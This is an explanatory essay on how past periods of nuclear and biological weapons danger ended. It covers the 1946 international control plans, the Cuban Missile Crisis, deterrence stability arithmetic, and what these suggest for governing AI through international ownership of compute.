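# How earlier periods of acute technological danger ended, and what they suggest for AI

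## The dangerous periods and what counts as leaving one

Nuclear weapons gave governments the ability to destroy a city in an instant and, from the 1960s, a whole country within an hour. Over the same decades, several states secretly developed biological weapons, which by official estimates could kill as many people with a few dozen kilograms of bacteria. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and nobody has carried out a biological attack on the scale of those estimates.

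Historians and strategists have long asked why earlier periods of acute technological danger ended, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to ask too. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) expected humanity to confront powerful new technologies and weapons within decades, some perhaps arising from AI, and studied the first years of the atomic age for lessons on how to govern them.

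An acute danger period is a span of years when a technology makes catastrophe possible at short notice and no lasting arrangement keeps the risk low. An exit is a lasting fall in that risk. The decades after 1945 were acutely dangerous because nuclear weapons could destroy so much and reach their targets so quickly, several governments held them, and an accident or misjudgement could trigger their use.

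### Bombs and missiles

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from the nuclei of atoms. In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. The usual fuels are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and the reaction sustains itself only in a piece above a minimum size, called the critical mass. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?*, the Hiroshima bomb exceeded the critical mass by shooting a hollow cylinder of uranium-235 at a plug of the same metal, each too small to sustain the reaction alone.

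The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which must be either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which will not sustain an explosive reaction, so bomb-makers have to raise the share of uranium-235. Plutonium is made in reactors and must then be separated from the spent fuel in a chemical plant. The United States did this for its weapons at Hanford in Washington State and at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to IEER's *Fissile Material Basics*. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first-generation bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that an advanced programme could need as little as 3.5 kilograms.

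Engineers state a bomb's yield as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons, and a megaton is a million. The Los Alamos report *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions* gives 15 kilotons for Hiroshima, give or take 20 per cent, and 21 kilotons for Nagasaki, give or take 10 per cent.

Hydrogen bombs also use fusion, in which light nuclei join under extreme heat and pressure. A fission explosion supplies both. The first full-scale test, in November 1952, released 10.4 megatons, roughly 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The device weighed 82 tons, and TIME notes that it was not a deliverable weapon. Deliverable bombs became feasible by the spring of 1954, when the American Castle tests showed that a megaton bomb could weigh less than 10,000 pounds.

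The designers of these tests could badly misjudge the yield. Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, reached 15 megatons when its planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). It exploded on a coral islet and produced enormous quantities of fallout. Some fell on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, and some on twenty-three Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the danger zone the US Navy had marked. The Soviet Union's largest test, in October 1961, reached 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the Hiroshima yield, but left far less fallout because the fireball never touched the ground.

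An intercontinental ballistic missile can fly between Russia and the United States in less than thirty minutes, while a bomber needs hours. From those thirty minutes, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, subtracts the time US crews need to launch their own missiles, which is two minutes on land and twelve on submarines. That leaves at most eighteen to twenty-eight minutes to detect the attack, judge whether it is real, brief the president and decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates that the president would have less than ten of those minutes. Bruce Blair, a disarmament specialist and former missile launch officer, put the limit at ten in The Japan Times (2017). These figures describe recent American procedure, but flight time depends on distance and physics and was much the same in the Cold War.

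The pressure to decide quickly comes from land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos where an attacker can destroy them before they launch. According to a 1968 history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to the threat that Soviet submarines posed to the silos (excerpts published by the National Security Archive, 2019). Under such a doctrine, the United States would launch its missiles while the enemy's warheads were still in flight, on the evidence of sensors alone. Planners wrote the option into the American war plan in the Carter and Reagan years. Launching on warning protects the missiles, but it also means that a faulty signal could start a war. The United States has received false warnings of nuclear attack several times, according to analysts cited by the Congressional Research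 Service.

Such a mistake could soon happen in several countries. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and each had its own chain of command and its own disputes.

### Biological weapons

*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) defines biological warfare agents as living organisms, or infective material from them, that are intended to cause disease or death and that work by multiplying in the person, animal or plant attacked. Toxins such as ricin and botulinum, which are poisons made by living things, do not multiply, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers them too. An army might use an agent tactically, to contaminate one water supply, or strategically, against a population or its crops.

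Biological weapons programmes favoured anthrax because its spores survive storage and transport, and can be made in bulk and spread through the air, although the disease does not pass from person to person. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* repeats a World Health Organization estimate that 50 kilograms released over a densely populated city would cause 125,000 infections and 95,000 deaths. Wilson, in *Biological Terrorism*, cites a 1993 projection by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress, that 100 kilograms released upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, at least as many as a hydrogen bomb. The range is wide because the result depends on wind, weather and particle size, and nobody has tested such a release on a city.

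*Anthrax revisited* counts at least eight governments with known or suspected offensive programmes that included anthrax. Both superpowers also worked on plague, according to *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present*, and developed ways to release the bacteria as an aerosol instead of relying on infected fleas. The United States ended its offensive work in 1969 without having made significant quantities of plague, while Soviet scientists went on to produce a great deal that resisted several drugs. The foreword to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) warned that weapons of mass destruction put killing on a vast scale within reach of small nations and even subnational groups.

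Grunden and Tuovinen put the delay between a biological attack and its effect at days or even weeks, so a president would have had more than ten minutes to decide how to respond to anthrax. The delay reduces the pressure to retaliate at once, but the victim may not know who attacked, or at first that anyone did. Governments could also hide their programmes, and some admitted to them only after closing them. However, many agents are too fragile to survive the heat and shock of an exploding shell, and Grunden and Tuovinen list such technical limits among the possible reasons why biological weapons were never used on a mass scale. Biological weapons therefore fit the description of an acute danger period less well than nuclear weapons do on speed and reliability, but at least as well on the number of holders and the ease of concealment.

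### Annual risk and the three kinds of exit

Annual risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened already. If that probability is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years is

(1 − p)^n

At an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of surviving the 45 years from 1946 to 1990 is 0.99^45, or about 64 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it is about 96 per cent. Over a century, the same two rates give 37 and 90 per cent. Both rates are illustrative, and estimates of the actual risk during the Cold War differ widely.

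In practice, risk varies from year to year, so the chance of surviving a period has to be calculated by multiplying the chances for each year. Suppose that 44 years carried a risk of 0.1 per cent each and a single crisis year carried 20 per cent. The chance of surviving all 45 years would be about 77 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if the crisis year had been like the others. How the risk changes over the long run matters more. Any constant risk, however small, makes the catastrophe certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a tenth of its value every year, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 90 per cent. Leaving a dangerous period therefore requires a lasting fall in the risk, and a calm decade is not enough if the risk can rise again afterwards.

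Such a fall can happen in three ways. People can prevent the weapon from being built, or keep those who lack it from getting it. They can manage the danger by leaving the weapons in place but making their use unlikely, for instance with forces that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike. Or the motive can disappear, because the holders no longer have a quarrel serious enough to use the weapon over. Prevention fails when one government cheats successfully. Management fails when one false alarm is believed at the wrong moment. Good relations fail when they sour, which may take only a change of leader.

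### From 1945 to 1991

The first attempt to prevent nuclear arsenals began within a year of Hiroshima and ended within eighteen months of it (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). Most of the arms control agreements came much later, after countries had built their arsenals.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August. |
| 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control on 14 June; the Soviet Union abstains in the vote of 31 December, and the plan soon lapses. |
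| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 1952 | Britain tests an atomic bomb, the United States a hydrogen device. |
| 1954 | Castle Bravo spreads fallout across the Marshall Islands. |
| 1957 | The Soviet Union tests an intercontinental missile. |
| 1960 | France tests a bomb. |
| 1962 | The Cuban Missile Crisis brings the superpowers close to war. |
| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ban all but underground tests. |
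| 1964 | China tests a bomb. |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. |
| 1969 | The United States renounces biological weapons. |
| 1972 | The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature (in force from 1975); Washington and Moscow agree their first limits on long-range missiles. |
| 1987 | Washington and Moscow agree to scrap their intermediate-range missiles on land. |
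| 1991 | The two sides sign a treaty to cut long-range arms in July; the Soviet Union dissolves in December. |

People who have studied these years give six answers to the question of why humanity came through them.

- International control was the right remedy: the plans of 1946 failed, but they picked out the materials and plants that inspectors still watch today.
- Deterrence worked, because once each superpower could answer any attack with devastating force, neither could gain by starting a war.
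- Treaties, alliances and pressure kept the number of nuclear states small, which left fewer ways for a war to begin.
- The rivalry itself ended, and with it the reason that either side had to use its arsenal.
- Governments can give up a weapon that they judge not worth having, as the United States did with biological arms in 1969.
- The world was lucky, and crises and false alarms that could have led to war happened not to.

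International control, limits on the number of nuclear states and renunciation all work by prevention. Deterrence manages the danger, and the end of the rivalry removed the motive. If luck is the right explanation, the world has survived so far but is still in the dangerous period, and the annual risk may be no lower than before.

### What so few cases can teach

Survival by itself is weak evidence that the risk was low. If someone thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and 45 years then pass without a nuclear war, they should raise their probability of the lower risk only from 50 to 60 per cent. The change is small because even at 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for 45 years is nearly two in three.

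Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic years as close to a single observation, because one large shock to the decisions of the time could have produced a different ending. They therefore advise against using the outcome as the main evidence, and instead examine how leaders took in information, formed beliefs and devised strategy during the episode. A historian can study each of the dozens of decisions in a single crisis, even though the crisis had only one ending. This approach has a precedent in research on organisations, which also have to learn from accidents and crises that seldom recur. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) reviews strategies for doing so.

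The danger exposed by Castle Bravo, a US nuclear test in 1954, ended, loosely speaking, with the test ban of 1963, though slightly different events might have brought the ban sooner or not at all. The steps along the way are easier to learn from. The US government had meant to keep the details of the test secret, but they came out when a fishing boat returned to port with a sick crew. Protests spread, and Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea in April 1954. According to a memorandum in the National Security Archive collection, they believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking a moratorium. A government that leads in any technology and cannot be sure that its rival will comply has the same reason to refuse a pause.

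## The case for international ownership of atomic energy

Eight years before the Joint Chiefs rejected a halt to testing, a group of American officials and scientists also expected rivals to cheat, but drew the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that the American lead would not last and that no government could safely trust another with the technology, so no government, including the United States, should have it. They wanted an international body to own the uranium mines and the plants that turn ore into fissile material.

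*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which set out the plan for international ownership, started from three claims that the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had made in a joint declaration on 15 November 1945: atomic weapons were a means of destruction without precedent, no adequate military defence against them was possible, and no single nation could keep a monopoly on them. The report acknowledged that the claim about monopoly was the most controversial. Some experts doubted that other countries had the industry or the know-how to make a bomb, but competent scientists everywhere already knew the main findings, the industry required was the ordinary industry of a modern economy, and the incentive to catch up was overwhelming. The report predicted that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and the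 Soviet Union tested a bomb in less than four.

They also thought the United States would do badly in a world where many countries had the bomb, because it was reluctant to start wars and atomic weapons gave the greatest advantage to whoever struck first and by surprise.

### Bohr's appeal for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had reached a similar view before anyone had a bomb. He learned of the Anglo-American project when he reached England after escaping from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. He wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt in July 1944 and discussed it with him that August, as he recounted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He warned that without agreed control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

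Bohr argued that governments could prevent a secret arms race only by opening their science, industry and military preparations to one another, but that none would concede so much unless all received a guarantee of common security in return. He thought the work of making the explosive material was distinctive enough for supervision to succeed, provided that inspectors had a right of entry.

Bohr also thought that the offer had to come early, while the Allies were still fighting on the same side. Once countries were far along in preparing to compete, the offer would look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept. An early offer would also let the powers discuss what each would concede, which was the only way for any of them to find out whether the others were sincere. According to a recollection in The New York Review of Books, Bohr had close friends among Soviet scientists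 and was quite certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things then stood.

Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), a note of 19 September ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project), they rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. By the time the United States proposed international control, it had destroyed two cities and was the only country with the bomb, which was close to the situation Bohr had wanted to avoid.

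### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic policy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, was their physicist. They finished in March and described the result as "a place to begin".

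The consultants first considered a treaty that would outlaw atomic bombs, with inspectors to enforce it, but unanimously concluded that it would give no security. Atomic energy is dual-use, and most of the work from the mine to the bomb is the same for peaceful and harmful purposes. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium. If governments owned such reactors and merely promised not to use the plutonium in bombs, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended.

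*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of catching a diversion of uranium. They would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. Able engineers would not want such a job, and those who took it would fall behind in their field. The consultants observed that one "cannot look intelligently for a factor" whose principle one has never heard of, and the people under inspection might be hiding such a factor.

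Advocates of international ownership objected to relying on inspection mainly for political reasons. They argued that if several countries were free to develop atomic energy, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that this suspicion would give each a reason to cheat. More inspectors would not remove the suspicion and might make it worse, since every awkward question put to a factory manager would challenge his country's good faith.

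### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed that only an international agency be allowed to mine uranium. Any other mine would then be a violation, whatever the miners said it was for, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of such a mine a "red light". A purpose-based ban forbids an activity only when it serves a forbidden purpose, so it offers no such signal. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who finds a mine has learned almost nothing.

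The agency, which the consultants called the Atomic Development Authority, would therefore take over the steps they classed as dangerous: mining and refining uranium and thorium, enriching uranium, producing and separating plutonium, and researching atomic explosives. Thorium was on the list because a reactor that already has uranium can turn thorium into another explosive material.

Everything else could stay with governments, universities and companies, under licence where necessary. An activity counted as safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, even with little supervision and regardless of the operator's intentions. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were the clearest case, followed by small research reactors. Power stations were more doubtful. The consultants would allow them if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have treated to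 make it unsuitable for bombs, and if their design left no room to insert fresh uranium or thorium. But dangerous reactors would have to make that fuel. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, so an international monopoly would produce roughly half of the world's atomic power.

The Authority would run its own laboratories and even study bombs, so that nobody could surprise it with a new way of making them. Its staff would do most of their inspecting during other work, as geologists surveyed for ore and engineers visited the reactors to which the Authority leased fuel. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to grant access. The consultants thought these arrangements would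 attract talented people who would not join a police force.

### A year's warning

An international owner cannot stop a government from sending soldiers into a plant on its own soil. The consultants accepted this and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations so that none would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those within its borders. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expected that a seizure would immediately alert other nations, and that the country responsible would then need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.

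The plan offered warning more than prevention. In its worst case, countries would have started a race for the bomb at the same time, each with its own plants but no finished bombs. They would have had far more time to respond than they did once missiles arrived. But the plan would have worked only if stocks of usable explosive were small, nobody had a hidden plant, and the other powers acted on the warning.

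The move to international ownership would take years. The Authority would begin with raw materials, since it could control little else until it knew where the ore was. The United States would release its knowledge in stages: first the theory that other delegations needed to judge the plan, then the practical methods for each activity as the Authority took it on, and perhaps weapons research last. The consultants left negotiators to decide when the United States would give up its bombs and its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* pointed out that if the scheme collapsed halfway, those plants would still be on American soil and the United States would be in a favourable position. This was meant to reassure Washington, but it also gave Moscow a reason to worry about the transition.

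### Where the technical hopes failed

The plan's most publicised technical idea was denaturing, which Time magazine called the plan's "heart & soul". This meant mixing the explosive with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. Chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so recovering the explosive would require a smaller plant of the same general type as Oak Ridge.

On 9 April 1946 the State Department published a clarification by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that for some explosives, denaturing would only make a weapon much less effective. Building a plant to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plant already existed. They still expected denaturing to help, but not to provide safety by itself. These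 limits weaken the plan more than the scientists acknowledged, because the Authority was going to put enrichment plants on the territory of several powers, and a government that seized one might already have the equipment to undo the denaturing.

The consultants were also too confident when they judged in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that nobody could maintain fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a hydrogen device less than seven years later. The mistake mattered less because control of uranium would also have covered the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb. But by 1950, State Department officials were considering whether new sources of neutrons might one day be used to make bomb material from thorium without any natural uranium.

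The consultants' most serious error was about uranium ore. They knew that traces of uranium were widespread but believed that rich deposits were few, so a monopoly on mining looked practical. By the 1950s ore had proved more plentiful, and controlling the mines was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). An illegal enrichment plant or reactor would still have been a warning sign, but it would have come later than illegal mining. The consultants had at least asked only for arrangements that would hold for "the next decade or two", and had given the Authority the job of redrawing the line between safe and dangerous activities as the science changed.

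### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead", according to the text kept by Atomic Archive. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that the consultants had deliberately left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch kept the Authority but also called for immediate and certain penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could block. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, in a passage quoted in the Australian foreign minister's cable *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*.

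His reasoning was sound but incomplete. A year's warning is of little use if the offender can veto the response, but the consultants had not relied on the Security Council to respond, because the other powers would have had their own plants and could have armed themselves. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who criticised the veto clause in private called it "unrealistic".

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that put prohibition first. Governments would agree never to make, hold or use atomic weapons. They would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time. Measures to check compliance would come later, and the veto would stay. In *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper account from that July, Gromyko defended this order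 by saying that nobody could reconcile making atomic weapons with using atomic energy only for peace. His plan would also have ended the American monopoly at once, whereas Baruch's would have let it continue after the treaty was signed. The weakness of Gromyko's plan, which the consultants had also found in a simple ban, was that it depended entirely on good faith, and for some months it would not even have had inspectors.

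| | Acheson-Lilienthal (March) | Baruch (14 June) | Gromyko (19 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns or leases mines and owns dangerous plants | The same | No international owner |
| Inspection | Limited, mainly of raw materials | By the Authority, with violations open to punishment | To follow once the ban is in force |
| Sanctions | None specified | Immediate and certain | National laws within six months |
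| Veto | Not addressed | None over punishment | Stays |
| Who disarms, and when | United States, in stages open to negotiation | United States, once the Authority can ensure that no other state can build a bomb | Any holder, in practice the United States, within three months |

*The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) gives the American date for disarmament in Baruch's version. Neither government changed its basic position over the next six months, though Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

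The commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) dated the vote to 30 December in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, but many later accounts give 31 December, the deadline for sending the report to the Security Council. The ten in favour were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. They backed an agency that would manage the crucial plants itself, and a treaty under which no country could veto punishment. They also noted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which would have let countries respond without the Security Council.

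Kihss called the day a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. The Department of Energy's account, which draws on diplomatic records, is more believable. It describes the exchange as a debate in name only. The recommendations still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

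### The idea revived for AI

Summerscales reports in a Los Alamos journal that many people see the lessons of the 1946 plan as newly important because of AI, and that advanced AI may need international safeguards like those once proposed for nuclear material. Nic Lewis, a historian at the laboratory, asks in the same article, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" He argues that only a large international coalition acting in good faith can prevent a runaway arms race in thermonuclear weapons or generative AI.

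This borrows Bohr's argument that governments should approach each other before their programmes are too far advanced to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe also discuss the dual-use problem. The planners of the 1940s rejected a ban on atomic technology because it would have sacrificed the benefits, and looked for an arrangement that would reduce the danger and share the gains. AI presents the same choice, with much larger economic benefits already visible. Zaidi and Dafoe are encouraged that international ownership, which would normally have seemed naive, became the official policy of the only country with the bomb and won support from people who cared chiefly about national power. They take this as a sign that such schemes can become politically possible, but warn that the support may be fleeting or cynical.

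A good-faith coalition is much looser than the Atomic Development Authority. The consultants wanted an international owner because they had little confidence in good faith, and ownership made sense to them because nobody could build a bomb without uranium. Reviving that part of the plan for AI would require an equivalent ingredient. The obvious candidate is compute, which means the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the calculations run on them. If an international agency owned every large cluster of these chips, any unauthorised cluster would be a violation whatever its operators said it was for, though the agency would still have to find it.

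## The case for stable deterrence after the Cuban Missile Crisis

By 1960 four governments had tested an atomic bomb, and nobody expected the United States and the Soviet Union to hand their arsenals to an international owner. A group of American strategists worked on the narrower problem of how two governments that distrusted each other and meant to keep their weapons could avoid using them.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a Russian gain was not always an American loss, because both countries could lose. Unless one of them had already decided to attack, both would be safer if neither could gain by striking first. Both also wanted to avoid a war started by a false alarm or a third country. None of this required trust, and Schelling thought pretending to trust each other would only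 make the common interest harder to see. As an example of cooperation without trust, he recalled that ancient despots who hated one another had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass.

Schelling developed the idea with the political scientist Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). As Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers might agree about some things. Schelling and Halperin made the less obvious claim that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate on military policy itself, where most people assumed the conflict was sharpest. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled an arms control scholar who had always thought conflict and common interest were separable until he read the book.

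Two later writers used similar reasoning to explain why the Cold War never became a world war. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that two dominant powers are less likely to fall into a major war than several, and that nuclear weapons make the consequences of war so plain that leaders become careful. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace" and attributed it partly to fear of nuclear war and partly to the satellites that let each side watch the other's forces. Gaddis also asked, in a passage quoted by E-International Relations, whether it was "stretching things a bit" to call a period with so many limited wars a peace.

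### The crisis of October 1962

In July 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to deter an American invasion by putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th. According to the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, all the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on the 22nd and called a "quarantine" because a blockade implied a state of war. Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the sites continued, and American forces moved to the alert level just short of war.

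On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the Americans withdraw their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That day a Soviet officer in Cuba had a U-2 shot down against Moscow's wishes, and Jervis writes that this convinced Kennedy the situation was too dangerous to continue. American ships had also used depth charges against Soviet submarines, one of which, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert recalled, in a passage quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), that the news of the depth charges brought "the time of greatest worry to the President".

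Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone that night. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that, according to Kennedy, the generals wanted permission to shoot back in Cuba, and if they did, "a chain reaction will quickly start that will be very hard to stop". Kennedy said the president would promise publicly not to invade. When Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy replied that his brother saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing them but needed four to five months. The president could say nothing in public, Kennedy explained, because NATO had approved the missiles and a one-sided announcement would split the alliance. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, and on 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the bases in Cuba.

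In the State Department's account, Robert Kennedy only indicated that the United States planned to remove the Jupiters anyway. The Soviet record describes something closer to a bargain. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR* (Dobrynin, 1962), sent on 30 October, Kennedy confirmed an "understanding" about Turkey but refused to put it in writing. The Americans removed the Jupiters in April 1963. Only nine American officials had known of the deal, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), and those still alive did not fully acknowledge it until 1989. The secretaries of state and defence told Congress there had been no deal. For more than 25 years, the public could easily conclude that President Kennedy had won by standing firm, when both leaders had made concessions.

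The trade also removed a military danger. The Jupiters were easy to destroy, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack first in a crisis, before the missiles could be fired. Pool (1961) noted in *On Escalation and Deterrence* that writers on stability treated exposed first-strike weapons like these as "the villains of the piece". The United States replaced the Jupiters with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean, which were hard for an attacker to find. During the crisis, Vice President Johnson, who never learned of the secret deal, suggested telling the Turks that replacing the missiles with Polaris would make a Soviet strike on them less likely.

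In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test. But the Soviet leadership also concluded that it needed more long-range missiles. Khrushchev had tried to make up for a shortage of them by placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba. His successors, who removed him in 1964, built long-range missiles at home, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States.

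### When striking first pays

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. If both sides have one, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning that neither can stop the other from destroying it. In 1953 Oppenheimer compared the superpowers to "two scorpions in a bottle", a line that Kluth repeats in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

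Even under mutual vulnerability, a government may fire its silo missiles early in a crisis to avoid losing them. Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, depends on the number, accuracy and location of the weapons.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and no other nuclear forces. Each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at, independently of the others. The chance that two warheads aimed at the same silo both fail is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so a pair has a 91 per cent chance of destroying it.

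If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 at 500 silos, two at each, can destroy about 455. He then has no missiles left and faces 545. He could destroy 700 by aiming one warhead at every silo, but he would still have no missiles left and face 300. If each missile carries ten warheads, he needs only 200 missiles to aim two warheads at every silo. They destroy about 910 silos and leave him with 800 missiles.

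| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Enemy missiles destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 455 | 0 | 545 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 910 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 667 | 910 | 333 | 90 |
| 10 | 200 | 910 | 800 | 90 |

If an attacker fires two warheads at each enemy missile, each of his missiles destroys 0.455 × m enemy missiles on average, where m is the number of warheads it carries. He therefore destroys more missiles than he uses only if each of his carries at least three warheads.

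Even in the worst case for the victim, the 90 surviving missiles carry 900 warheads, enough to ruin any country. A government that cared only about its own cities would have no reason to attack in any row of the table. Strategists disagreed about whether the attacker's remaining 800 missiles mattered. Albert Wohlstetter thought a secure balance was hard to achieve, and his article *The Delicate Balance of Terror* questioned the common assumption that nuclear war was extremely unlikely. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026), others thought a few survivable weapons were enough, because nuclear arms reach a strategic plateau beyond which more of them add little advantage.

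Wohlstetter's worry carries most weight when leaders already expect war. Let S be the damage a country would suffer if the enemy struck first, F the damage it would suffer if it struck first itself, and q the probability that the enemy is about to strike. If peace costs nothing, the expected damage from waiting is q × S, and striking first looks better when

q > F / S

If striking first would spare a country only a tenth of the damage it would suffer by being struck first, its leaders would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming to have reason to strike. If it would spare four-fifths, they would need to be only more than 20 per cent sure. A government that wanted peace could then have a reason to start a war, and its enemy, knowing this, would have more reason to attack first. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A government can reduce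 the danger by giving its enemy less cause to expect an attack or by making a first strike less useful.

### Giving the enemy less cause to expect an attack

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final answer read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install the hotline, a direct link for use in emergencies. It was a teleprinter circuit, not the telephone people often imagine. Written text gave the translators time and left less room for misunderstanding.

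If American radar appeared to show incoming missiles, the president could now use the hotline to ask Moscow about them. A Soviet leader who had launched an attack would deny it too, so a denial would be most believable when he had little to gain from attacking. The hotline therefore works better between countries whose forces are already hard to destroy.

Electronic locks called permissive action links guard against someone firing a nuclear weapon without orders. An American warhead fitted with one will not arm until its crew enters a code held by higher command. Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the crisis. Some of those weapons were on allied bases, where allied crews helped operate the missiles. The crisis soon showed how much a local officer could do on his own authority, when one ordered the U-2 over Cuba shot down.

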